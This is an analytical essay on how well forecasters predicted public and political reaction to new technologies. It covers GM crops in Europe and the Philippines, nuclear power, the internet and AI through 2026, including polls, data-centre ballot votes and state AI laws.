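Distrust and the lack of benefits explain why many Europeans disliked the crops, but the American polls suggest that dislike alone was not enough to prompt action. The retailers and the voting rules better explain why Europe acted, and they would have been easier to foresee. Industry officials had identified the weakness in the approval system in 1991, and only the number of countries that used it surprised them.

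### The case for trade protection

American officials often described the policy as protection for European farmers. Farm exports were worth $50 billion a year to the United States, more than 7% of all its exports, according to Bereano and Kraus in *The Politics of Genetically Engineered Foods*. The US government estimated that the halt cost American maize growers about $300 million a year in lost sales. The economists Kym Anderson and Lee Ann Jackson argued in 2003 that European farmers could gain more from keeping GM produce out than from growing it, because their American competitors would gain more from the seeds than they would. That would help explain why Europe's farm lobby did not fight harder for the technology.

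The pattern of imports counts against protectionism as the main motive. Europe grows little soy and had few soy farmers to protect, yet soybeans caused the first and loudest dispute. The EU then kept importing them in large quantities to feed its livestock. European companies were also among the leaders in developing GM crops. A Belgian firm had made the first insect-resistant tobacco in 1987, and British, German and Swiss firms had GM crops of their own to sell. The halt hurt these companies at home, and in 2012 Germany's BASF moved its plant biotechnology headquarters to the United States. Protectionism may have made the policy easier for some governments to accept, but it does not explain why supermarkets, which buy from farmers and want low prices, acted before ministers did.

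### Gene editing in 2026

Newer methods can change a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In July 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants changed this way fell under the 2001 GMO law, so they needed the same approvals and labels as other GMOs. The European Commission proposed a separate law for them in July 2023. After almost three years of negotiation, partly over patents, EU governments adopted it on 21 April 2026, as ERA Portal Austria's *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems* (2026) reports. The European Parliament approved it on 17 June.

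The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (2026) creates two classes of plants. Plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced count as ordinary plants once national authorities have checked them. Plants with more complex changes still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GMO label. Lawyers at Osborne Clarke describe this as a move from judging how a plant was made to judging its final genetic make-up, which brings the EU closer to the approach American regulators took in 1992. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce known insecticides cannot enter the first class, so the two traits that started the dispute remain under the strict rules.

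The law entered into force on 16 July 2026, but most of it applies only from July 2028, ten years after the court ruling. In September 2026 the European Commission was still collecting evidence for the detailed rules. Farm organisations welcomed the law. *Council Adopts Regulation on New Genomic Techniques* (2026), from the European Commission's IP Helpdesk, noted before the vote that some members of the Parliament were expected to contest the deal. Nobody yet knows whether the supermarkets will accept the products.

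### Golden Rice

Golden Rice was supposed to answer the complaint that GM crops did nothing for the people who ate them. It contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, a vitamin many poor children in Asia lack. Its inventors announced it in 2000 and arranged for small farmers to have it without paying royalties. The International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines later aimed to release it there in about 2013. That target slipped for both technical and political reasons. Some early varieties yielded less than ordinary rice, and activists tore up a trial plot in August 2013.

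The Philippine government approved Golden Rice for commercial growing in July 2021. In October 2022 Greenpeace and Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the courts for a *writ of kalikasan*, a remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. On 17 April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and a Bt eggplant. According to the Inquirer, it cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about their effects, though few new products could meet that standard. The government's rice institute, PhilRice, appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the case was still under review that December, with the ban in force and the government's seed distribution projects halted. Several provinces had their own bans.

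According to the same article, the Philippines had 741,000 hectares of GM maize, up from about 11,000 two decades earlier. Most of it feeds animals. Filipinos accepted this crop, which benefits farmers, but went to court over one meant for malnourished children. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a visible benefit to consumers is enough to win public acceptance.

In April 2026 Philippine regulators approved another GM rice, enriched with iron and zinc. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports that Masipag called for its immediate suspension. Industry groups have started to address judges directly. ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) reports that ISAAA ran a workshop with the seed company Bayer in September 2025, while the Golden Rice appeal was pending. A year later, ISAAA and the trade association CropLife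 brought members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals, to a two-day event with a tour of a seed plant.

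## Forecasts of the reaction to AI, 2021 to 2026

Most forecasters of nuclear power and GM crops either didn't say how they expected the public to react or said it too vaguely to score. Since 2021, some AI forecasters have been more exact, publishing dated predictions, several with numbers, about how much the public would worry and what governments would do. Many of those dates have passed. Most of the forecasts were for only a year ahead, so they were easier to get right than a 1972 forecast about 2000.

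### What 421 forecasters expected of the public

Starting in late 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI to a general audience, invited people to predict eleven facts about AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three quarters reported some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. People with these views had reason to expect the public would soon be alarmed too.

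One question tested that expectation. Every month the polling company Gallup asks about 1,000 American adults to name the country's most important problem, and sorts the answers into categories, one of which is "advancement of computers/technology". Forecasters had to predict that category's average share of the answers over the last four months of 2025, according to the rules in Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*. The share had been about 0.4% in late 2024. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was 0.625%.

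The forecasters were right that concern would rise, but they expected it to grow fivefold when it grew by a little over half. Epoch AI's analyst suspected that many had simply picked a small round number. A few went above 5%, expecting lost jobs or safety fears to catch the public's attention. The estimate for the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, was 1.15%, which was closer but still almost double the result.

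The same people underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19 billion. If worry grew in step with use, a group that underestimated revenue should have underestimated worry too, but AI barely registered in Gallup's poll while revenue nearly quintupled.

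The median forecaster expected the best AI model to solve 62% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of professional cybersecurity challenges, but the best model solved 82%. Some respondents had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores because they would bring scrutiny, but companies published them.

Staff of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped write the questions, predicted public concern more accurately than the typical respondent. They expected a slower rise, according to the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They are among the people most worried about AI, so forecasters who are alarmed themselves do not necessarily expect others to be.

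### The forecasts for 2026

The 2026 edition of the survey, which closed on 25 January, asked respondents to forecast the result of the year's last YouGov poll on whether AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The result is the share of optimists minus the share of pessimists, which was −11 points when the survey opened. Traders in *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, put the chance of another negative result at about 86% and the chance of a result below −20 at about a third. The organisers will settle the question after the year ends, or call it ambiguous if YouGov has not asked anything comparable since June.

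The researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for December 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Cotra expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the top problem, with a one-in-five chance each of less than 1% and more than 7%. Gallup's monthly table, *Most Important Problem*, shows a share of under 0.5% from May to July and 1% from August to October. Unless the share jumps in December, the result will be at the bottom of Cotra's range.

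Cotra also expected optimists about AI to outnumber pessimists by four points, because a recent poll by the political analyst David Shor had found them ahead by that much. YouGov's question had put pessimists ahead by 11 points. The two polls differ by 15 points, which is more than most changes in opinion over a year, so a fair test of Cotra's forecast requires a poll worded like Shor's.

Two forecasts for 2028 imply a much larger rise. In Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, 96 forecasters put the share at 11.7% in January 2028. McGuire's *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further and predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in that year's presidential election. McGuire argues that the abilities of the best models double about every four months, which would make them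 roughly 250 times more capable by the election, and that people who lose their jobs will not accept arguments about productivity. The AI Digest respondents who forecast more than 5% for 2025 reasoned similarly. They may have been wrong only about the timing, but Gallup's figures so far show little sign of the steep rise that the 2028 forecasts require.

### A public scorecard

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review from the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses, a success rate of 57% if a partial hit counts as half. A breakdown by topic covers 57 of the predictions made up to 2024.

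| Topic | Score | Predictions | Hits | Partial hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 75% | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Policy | 67% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Biology, safety and media | 67% | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Research | 63% | 16 | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Hardware | 44% | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Geopolitics | 38% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Investment | 38% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The report's authors conclude that they predict technology and the companies that build it better than they predict dealmakers and governments. The table only weakly supports this. Policy scored higher than research, and if one of the four geopolitical predictions had been a hit instead of a miss, geopolitics would have matched research at 63%. Coin tosses would get at least four out of six predictions right about a third of the time, and at most one out of four right almost as often. Policy and geopolitics together scored 55% on ten predictions,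 against 67% on 26 for industry and research, but with so few cases that gap could easily be luck. The authors also choose which predictions to make and grade the results themselves, though they publish their reasons.

In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an open part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked the prediction a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls, so it had foreseen the reaction about three years too soon. It also correctly predicted that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments, which is one of the few forecasts in this field that a reaction would not come.

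State of AI Report made its best call about the public in October 2025, when it predicted that local opposition to the data centres that train and run AI models would surge across the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) grades the prediction a partial hit because the November vote had not yet taken place.

### Two long essays

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, published the essay *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It gave an imagined history of each year up to 2026. Collier (2026) reviewed the essay with him in an interview for Asterisk magazine, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen training runs costing more than $100 million, a wave of hype in 2023, models that take longer to work through an answer, and AI assistants arriving in 2026.

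His forecasts about politics and society were less accurate. The essay described a flood of AI-written propaganda, much more AI censorship, and an internet that had split by 2026, with liberals and conservatives using different technology. Kokotajlo told Collier that he "basically missed this". Propaganda did appear, but on a smaller scale than he had feared, and the closest thing to a split was some users moving from X to Bluesky after Elon Musk bought Twitter. He overestimated the reaction, both from governments and parties that would use AI and from people who would build their own networks to escape it.

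Kokotajlo's usual explanation is that governments, companies and political campaigns were slower to use AI for bad purposes than he feared, but he told Collier he was no longer sure. He also suggested that he had extended a trend that then reversed. In 2021 many technology companies moderated political speech in ways that conservatives resented, and he assumed the companies would soon use AI to moderate more and conservatives would leave their platforms. Instead, companies cut back on moderation, and some moved closer to Donald Trump. Neither he nor Collier could rule out that there is much more covert propaganda than anyone has measured, since people who run fake accounts do not publish their results.

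His forecast about chips was too late rather than too early. The essay placed a fight between the United States and China over chip restrictions in 2024, but the American government imposed its main controls in October 2022. A few officials could restrict chips by issuing a rule, while the split in the internet depended on millions of people changing their habits.

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have a formal project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the work of an AI researcher, by 2027 or 2028. He thought officials would conclude that private start-ups could not keep such a system secure from China. National security agencies have since become more involved with AI companies, and in November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis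 Mission, which uses the Energy Department's laboratories and data to develop AI for science. But companies still build the most capable models with their own money, and the government has no project of the kind he described. The period his forecast covers runs to the end of 2028.

### Opinion in 2026

Americans have become steadily more negative about AI. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Max Roser of Our World in Data compared five surveys of randomly recruited respondents, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. In the Pew Research Center's June 2026 poll, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio was about two to one. The parties differed little, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited. In September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned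 that future AI could threaten human survival.

Other polls had similar results. In a spring poll by YouGov (2026) that let people choose several feelings, 54% were cautious about advances in AI and 47% were concerned. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, the largest rise in any age group. Experts are more hopeful than the public. According to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), 84% of AI experts expect AI to improve medical care over the next 20 years, compared with 44% of American adults.

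A negative opinion costs nothing to hold, and for most of this period few people acted on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, yet only 6% put AI among their two top issues. How important AI looks depends a great deal on the question:

| Poll | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|
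| Gallup, October 2026 | What is the country's most important problem? | 1% named technology |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | What are your two top issues? | 6% chose AI |
| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | Did AI and data centres affect your vote for Congress? | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

Gallup did not prompt respondents to think of AI, and most thought first of something else. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, put the economy, healthcare and the Iran war at the top of voters' priorities in October. The exit poll asked about AI directly and combined it with data centres, so its 56% certainly overstates how many people voted because of AI. But a forecaster who relied on Gallup alone in October would have concluded that AI hardly mattered in the election.

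### Local votes

In about a year, local residents went from objecting to individual data centres to passing bans. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures, 21 of them in Ohio. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for an extra review of industrial projects. Edgewater, Florida, added a ban to its city charter. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, voters removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it.

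*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that citizens rather than officials began more than half of the ballot measures on data centres, and that 77% of voters voted against the data centres. The residents' group Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages, and all ten passed. A network of political committees funded by AI investors, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent millions of dollars on races around the country, but *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) finds that the spending achieved little.

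Residents could act this quickly because a data centre needs land, water, electricity and usually a zoning decision, and each of these gives local people a chance to block it. An AI model needs no such local approval. Someone in Ohio can collect signatures against a data centre next door but has no local body to appeal to about chatbots. Several of the votes concerned no particular project, because voters had seen what happened in neighbouring towns and acted before a developer arrived.

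### States

One group of state AI laws covers the models themselves. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to test their largest models and be able to shut them down. A year later he signed a milder one, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

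The reaction lag for the California law was 37 months, measured from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That is short compared with the 19 years before Australia's age limit for social media, and legislators did not wait for a disaster. But the three laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and none of them stops a company from releasing a model.

The states' second response has been to restrict data centres, with governors moving faster than legislatures. New York paused data centre construction in July. In Texas the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to halt data centre permits. Six weeks later he lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had blamed him for the speed of construction and campaigned for a moratorium until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Democrats who opposed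 the construction boom also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia. In Georgia, Democrats took control of the Public Service Commission, which regulates electricity prices, for the first time since 1996.

Goldman Sachs estimates, in a figure Stanciuc cites, that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45% of the country's planned capacity. That figure depends on a forecast of how states will react. Governors' promises may not become rules, and McGuire counts more than 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states in 2025, while legislators have passed only a handful of major laws. An American forecaster who used the number of bills to predict a gene-splicing law in 1977 would have been wrong.

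### The federal government

The US federal government has done the least to restrain AI and the most to promote it. In April 2025 Congress passed a narrow law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a national framework that again proposed overriding state laws and included some federal protections for children.

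McGuire described the federal position that spring as close to no regulation and called it politically unsustainable. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national moratorium on data centres, which has not become law. The federal government has reacted strongly by trying to stop the states from restricting the industry, so a forecaster who counted only restrictions would record almost no federal reaction.

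### The amount of reaction, or its target

Some forecasters overestimated public concern about AI in 2025 by a factor of three. A year later, more than three quarters of those voting on data centres voted against them. Concern may have grown quickly after a slow start, or forecasters may have looked for it in the wrong place.

The reasons people give support the second explanation. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) reports a July 2026 Fox News poll in which 70% of voters opposed data centres, and opponents named energy and water far more often than dislike of AI. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. Gallup would probably classify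 a complaint about an electricity bill as a cost-of-living concern, so this kind of anger could spread across the country without changing the number AI Digest had asked about.

The survey's respondents are only partly to blame for this, because none of its eleven questions mentioned data centres, electricity or state law. The organisers chose a Gallup question because Gallup publishes a figure every month, which makes predictions easy to score, but the question measures only whether people consider technology the country's biggest problem. The State of AI Report did better because it predicted who would object to what, and how. Even so, its forecast was not clearly correct. Ruddock notes that voters were also thinking about grocery prices and the Trump administration's conduct, and that few statewide races are decided by one issue. The votes in Piqua and on Georgia's electricity commission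 are better evidence than Texas, because data centres or power bills were central to both.

Some people think opposition to data centres is really opposition to AI. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the vote "the early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". On this view, people dislike AI but cannot vote on it, so they vote on the building instead, and they mention water and electricity because a zoning board will accept those grounds. The polls fit this view, since opposition to data centres rose in the same period as negative views of AI, and among supporters of both parties. The reasons people give in public are not always their real ones, and a poll question that lets them choose several reasons will favour the most practical.

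Either way, the ballot measures restrict AI, because a company that cannot build a data centre in Ohio has to build elsewhere, wait or train with less computing power. Voters' motives matter more for what happens next. If they object mainly to their bills, a law that makes data centres pay for their own power and water should weaken the opposition, and companies could overcome it by paying. If they object to AI, the same law would change little. Texas may provide a test, because Hinojosa wants the moratorium to end once the legislature has passed such protections, and the session that could pass them ends in mid-2027.

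## Were the errors systematic?

People who forecast American concern about AI in late 2024 overestimated it, while the Atomic Energy Commission in 1972 made almost no allowance for resistance to nuclear power. The table compares these two cases with the other five. Where forecasters disagreed, it uses the most common view or the best-known forecast. Lags run from the start of wide use unless the cell gives another starting point.

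| Case | What forecasters expected | What came | Direction of the error | Lag | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, 1964 | A 32-hour week, earlier retirement and other federal laws | Retraining, which was already law, and tax cuts | Too much reaction | No limit on automation became law | Union contracts, tax cuts |
| US nuclear power, 1972 | Licences for at least 825 gigawatts by 2000 | Lawsuits, changing rules, state bans | Too little | 13½ years to the Calvert Cliffs ruling | Court rulings, agency rules, state laws |
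| Nuclear power abroad, 1974 | National programmes of a given size | Bigger programmes in France and Belgium, rejection in Italy | Mixed | Under 4 months from Fukushima to Germany's vote | Parliaments, courts, referendums |
| The internet, 1996 | States unable to control it | Chinese controls at once, European rules much later | Too little | 1 to 30 years | Government orders, then statutes |
| Gene splicing, 1977 | A federal statute | Conditions on research grants | Too much | Rules came before any harm | Funding rules |
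| GM crops in Europe, 1991 | Slow reviews in a few northern countries | A halt in approvals and withdrawal from supermarkets | Too little | Under 3 years from the first imports | Retailers' decisions, blocked votes |
| AI, 2024 | Public concern five times higher within a year | A rise of a little over half, then votes against data centres | Too much | 3 years from ChatGPT to California's law | State disclosure laws, local ballots |

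### Too little or too much

Forecasters expected too little reaction in three of the table's cases and too much in three others (automation, gene splicing and AI). For nuclear power outside the United States, the errors had no single direction. The table therefore doesn't support the claim that forecasters usually expect too little reaction.

Six cases are too few to show much anyway. If forecasts were equally likely to expect too much reaction or too little, at least five out of six would still expect too little 7 times in 64, or about 11% of the time, so even that result would have been weak evidence of a bias. An even split is the most likely result if forecasters are unbiased, but it doesn't prove that they are. If two thirds of all such forecasts expected too little reaction, a random six would still include three or fewer of them about 32% of the time.

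These six cases are all well known, so they are not a random sample. Historians prefer to write about fights, and this favours cases where forecasters expected too little reaction. The famous scares over automation and gene splicing favour cases where they expected too much. The tally also depends on what counts as a case. If James Watson's warning that embryo transfer would cause uproar around the world were counted separately, four forecasts would have expected too much reaction and three too little.

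Forecasts that left out the reaction went wrong more predictably than forecasts that described it. A growth curve that leaves out lawsuits can only underestimate their effect. The same is true of promotion. For example, the 1974 forecasts underestimated the size of the nuclear programmes that France and Belgium were starting. Forecasters who described the reaction had no common bias. The RAND panel, the journalists of 1977 and the AI survey's respondents overestimated it, while Barlow and Clinton underestimated it. Judging forecasters only by their growth curves would therefore wrongly suggest that they always underestimate politics.

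### At once or never

Forecasters may also misjudge timing by expecting institutions to act immediately or not at all, as many of these forecasts did. The 1964 memorandum on automation predicted radical public measures very soon, and in 1977 *Time* predicted that a gene-splicing law was about to pass. Barlow thought border controls on the internet would fail for good, and the nuclear forecasts for 2000 allowed no time for objections.

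Some forecasters who chose a date in between came close. The State of AI Report put the fight over chips about three years too early, and Kokotajlo put it two years too late. The errors were larger when a reaction required a legislature to act or millions of people to change their habits, and several of the predicted reactions never came.

In *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power*, the social psychologist Martin Bauer (1995) estimated that European publics started arguing about nuclear power roughly 20 years after its first commercial use, information technology after 12 to 15 years and biotechnology after 8 to 10. Bauer saw signs that the public was becoming more sensitive to technological issues. Part of the evidence was press coverage, which peaked in 1979 for nuclear power, 1984 for computers and 1989 for biotechnology. But Bauer had to combine German and Italian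 newspapers because no country had figures for all three.

Later controversies have also come quickly. British supermarkets dropped GM ingredients within three years of the first shipments, and Americans were voting on data centres four years after the release of ChatGPT. Binding rules have not sped up in the same way. The European Union's data protection regulation took effect 23 years after the internet opened to commerce, a longer lag than American nuclear power had before the Calvert Cliffs ruling. The lag for internet rules ranges from one year in China to 30 in Australia, so it can vary more between countries for one technology than it does between two technologies.

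Lags are usually shorter when counted from a visible harm. Germany's parliament voted to close the country's reactors less than four months after the Fukushima accident. China made implanting edited embryos a crime 27 months after He Jiankui's announcement. Britain's protections for children online took effect less than eight years after Molly Russell's death. In each case institutions did little for years or decades and then acted fairly fast, so neither "at once" nor "never" describes their response.

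### Form and target

The forecasters were worst at predicting what form the reaction would take. The RAND panel expected statutes, but the most concrete protection against machines came in union contracts. Nuclear planners counted on licensing boards, but their opponents won in an appeals court, and later a county government refused to plan an evacuation. In 1977 almost everyone watched Congress while the National Institutes of Health kept setting the rules for gene splicing through its grants. Europe's biotechnology companies worried about slow official reviews, but they lost their customers because of a decision by supermarket buyers. The AI survey measured worry over technology, but residents were objecting to data centres and electricity bills. The internet is a partial exception, because everyone had governments in mind.

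Blind guessing alone would produce some of this failure, because a reaction can take many forms. A forecaster who picked at random from five, such as a statute, an agency's rule, a court ruling, a boycott and a private contract, would be wrong 80% of the time and would get all six of six cases wrong 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

Definitions can also make the error look inevitable. Bauer uses "resistance" only for actions whose content and form the innovators did not expect. Challenges that follow established channels count as "opposition", and resistance becomes opposition once institutions accommodate it. By this definition innovators always misjudge resistance, because actions they expected would not count as resistance.

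Which technologies people resist follows a more regular pattern than how they resist them. Bauer pointed out that people resist a technology where it offers them a choice. A country either builds a nuclear plant or does not, and the plant stands in one place, costs a great deal and often belongs to the state. By 1990 there were 423 nuclear sites in 24 countries. Computers were small, cheap and spread across millions of homes and offices, and people could use them a little or a lot. Resistance is more concentrated when people face a single yes-or-no choice than when they face many small ones. Bauer therefore ranked resistance to nuclear power as strongest and to information technology as weakest, with biotechnology somewhere in between so far.

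In 1995 Bauer thought that artificial intelligence bothered mainly people who thought for a living, such as academics. AI now combines features of computers and power stations. People use the models privately, in many small ways, but the data centres are large, expensive and fixed to one site. The strongest resistance has formed around the data centres. Bauer's list of features would have been a better guide to the 2026 votes than a poll about the country's most important problem.

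### What the forecasters wanted and feared

Many forecasters had a stake in what they predicted. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted the reactors whose numbers it forecast, Barlow wanted a network without governments, and Clinton wanted Congress to approve closer trade with China. All three underestimated the reaction. But biologists had a stake in gene splicing too, and many of them expected a strict law because they feared one. The Office of Technology Assessment had no such stake and still underestimated European opposition to GM crops. Fear seems to distort forecasts as much as hope does, but the AI Futures Project's staff were an exception. Though alarmed about AI, they expected less public concern than the typical respondent to the AI survey.

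Lack of political expertise is a weaker explanation. It fits RAND's panels of engineers and scientists, but people who knew politics made similar mistakes. In 1977 an article in an environmental law journal forecast a statute on gene splicing, and in 1978 an aide to a House subcommittee thought the House would soon act on it. Clinton dismissed China's chances of controlling the internet while he was president. Goldsmith, a legal scholar, was more accurate because he asked what governments could reach rather than what politicians wanted.

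More of the cases fit a pattern of forecasters assuming that the politics of the day would last. The RAND panel answered its questionnaires during the automation panic. Journalists forecast a gene-splicing law at the height of the argument. In 1991 the Office of Technology Assessment found little public concern about GM crops in France, one of the five countries that blocked approvals in 1999. Kokotajlo extended a trend towards stricter moderation of online speech, and the trend reversed. So forecasters tended to expect too strong a reaction during a scare and too weak a reaction during a calm period.

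The Atomic Energy Commission does not fit this explanation. The Calvert Cliffs ruling had already disrupted its licensing, so if the agency had assumed that the politics of 1972 would continue, its forecast would have been lower.

### Long calm and sudden change

Political scientists have a theory of why institutions often do little for decades and then a great deal at once. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call it "punctuated equilibrium", a phrase from evolutionary biology. In this theory, governments, like people, can pay attention to only a few things at a time, so they leave most subjects to small communities of specialists, for example an agency, a congressional committee and the industry they deal with. Many of these communities can work at once, each making small adjustments in its own field.

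When a single interest dominates one of these communities, Baumgartner and colleagues call it a "policy monopoly". It depends on a favourable public image of its subject, which keeps outsiders away as long as they accept it. If the image changes, newcomers demand a say, and their arrival attracts more attention and more newcomers. Congress or the president then takes up the subject, and policy can change greatly in a short time. The new rules and agencies remain after the public loses interest.

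Their example is crime in the United States. In the late 1960s three measures rose together: press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who told Gallup it was the country's most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it. Congress passed a large crime act in 1968, and inflation-adjusted federal spending on crime and justice doubled between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together.

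Nuclear power fits the theory closely, which is unsurprising because the theory was partly based on it. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones, 1991), the proposal for the book that made the theory known, described how Americans expected very cheap nuclear power in 1955 but thought it dangerous two decades later. The book covered eight subjects, including pesticides, tobacco and car safety. In several of them, an industry lost arrangements that had helped it for decades.

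The other cases fit the theory less well. Attention to gene splicing jumped in 1976 and 1977, and members of Congress introduced 16 bills, but the specialists kept control. Automation received the same burst of attention, which led to a commission. Baumgartner and colleagues allow for such cases by holding that reaching the national agenda is necessary for a large change but does not guarantee one. This makes their theory hard to refute, and the theory cannot predict when a burst will come. It does explain why forecasters go wrong when they assume a period of calm or alarm will continue, because neither lasts.

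In a companion essay, Jones and two colleagues use the same Gallup question as the AI forecasts to compare the public's priorities with what Congress and other institutions did. They argue that the priorities show up most clearly where few obstacles stand between a demand and a decision, and that the link is weaker where many bodies must agree. A correct forecast of Gallup's figure would therefore be little help in predicting what Congress would do. A ballot measure on a data centre needs only signatures and a majority, so local opposition could win without any rise in the national figure.

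Bursts often follow accidents. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, harmful and fairly rare events that the public and officials learn about at the same time. They help groups that already want a change, who can point to them as proof. This pattern fits Germany after Fukushima, where an anti-nuclear movement and a closing date for the reactors already existed. It also fits Britain, where mad cow disease hardened opposition to a different technology. This pattern does not explain the collapse of American reactor orders, which came years before the Three Mile Island accident.

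The same accident can also push countries in opposite directions. *Innovation and Its Enemies*, by the economic historian Joel Mokyr (1996), quotes the sociologist James Jasper's observation that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl confirmed both America's drift away from nuclear power and France's commitment to it. An accident seems to speed up a shift already under way. A forecaster in 2010 could not have foreseen the tsunami, but could have seen which countries were most likely to react to an accident.

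### What people find frightening

To study why some hazards alarm people more than others, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate 30 hazards. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end of every scale. People saw its risks as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. They considered X-rays, which also involve radiation, far less risky. Ratings of dread, and of how likely an accident was to kill, predicted the groups' overall judgements of risk almost perfectly.

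*Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic's summary of this research, presents it as a way to predict how the public will respond to hazards. This approach would have worked for nuclear power, but its record on other technologies is uneven. The Pump Handle (2013), a public health blog, credits Slovic with predicting that DNA experiments would become controversial. But the Cambridge city council had held hearings on gene splicing 11 years before Slovic's article, so the prediction is more impressive as a forecast about GM food. The internet aroused little dread, but governments restricted it anyway, some because they feared their own citizens.

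In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues tried to explain why risks that experts rate as minor can cause great public concern and large economic effects. They argued that people learn about hazards through news coverage, social groups and institutions, which can strengthen or weaken their response. This helps explain why the same GM soybeans caused an uproar in Britain but almost none in the United States. The explanation is, however, easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because these influences can work in either direction.

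Fear of a technology also predicts public opinion better than it predicts action. Most Americans in 2026 worried about AI, yet hardly any named technology as the country's main problem. European surveys found widespread unease about GM food, but it was retailers and voting rules that turned this unease into a halt on GM food. Slovic's scales measure public unease but not the institutions that act on it.

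### Early control and late control

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily change a technology while it is new, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This "Collingridge dilemma" suggests that reactions will tend to come late and that late reactions will be weak.

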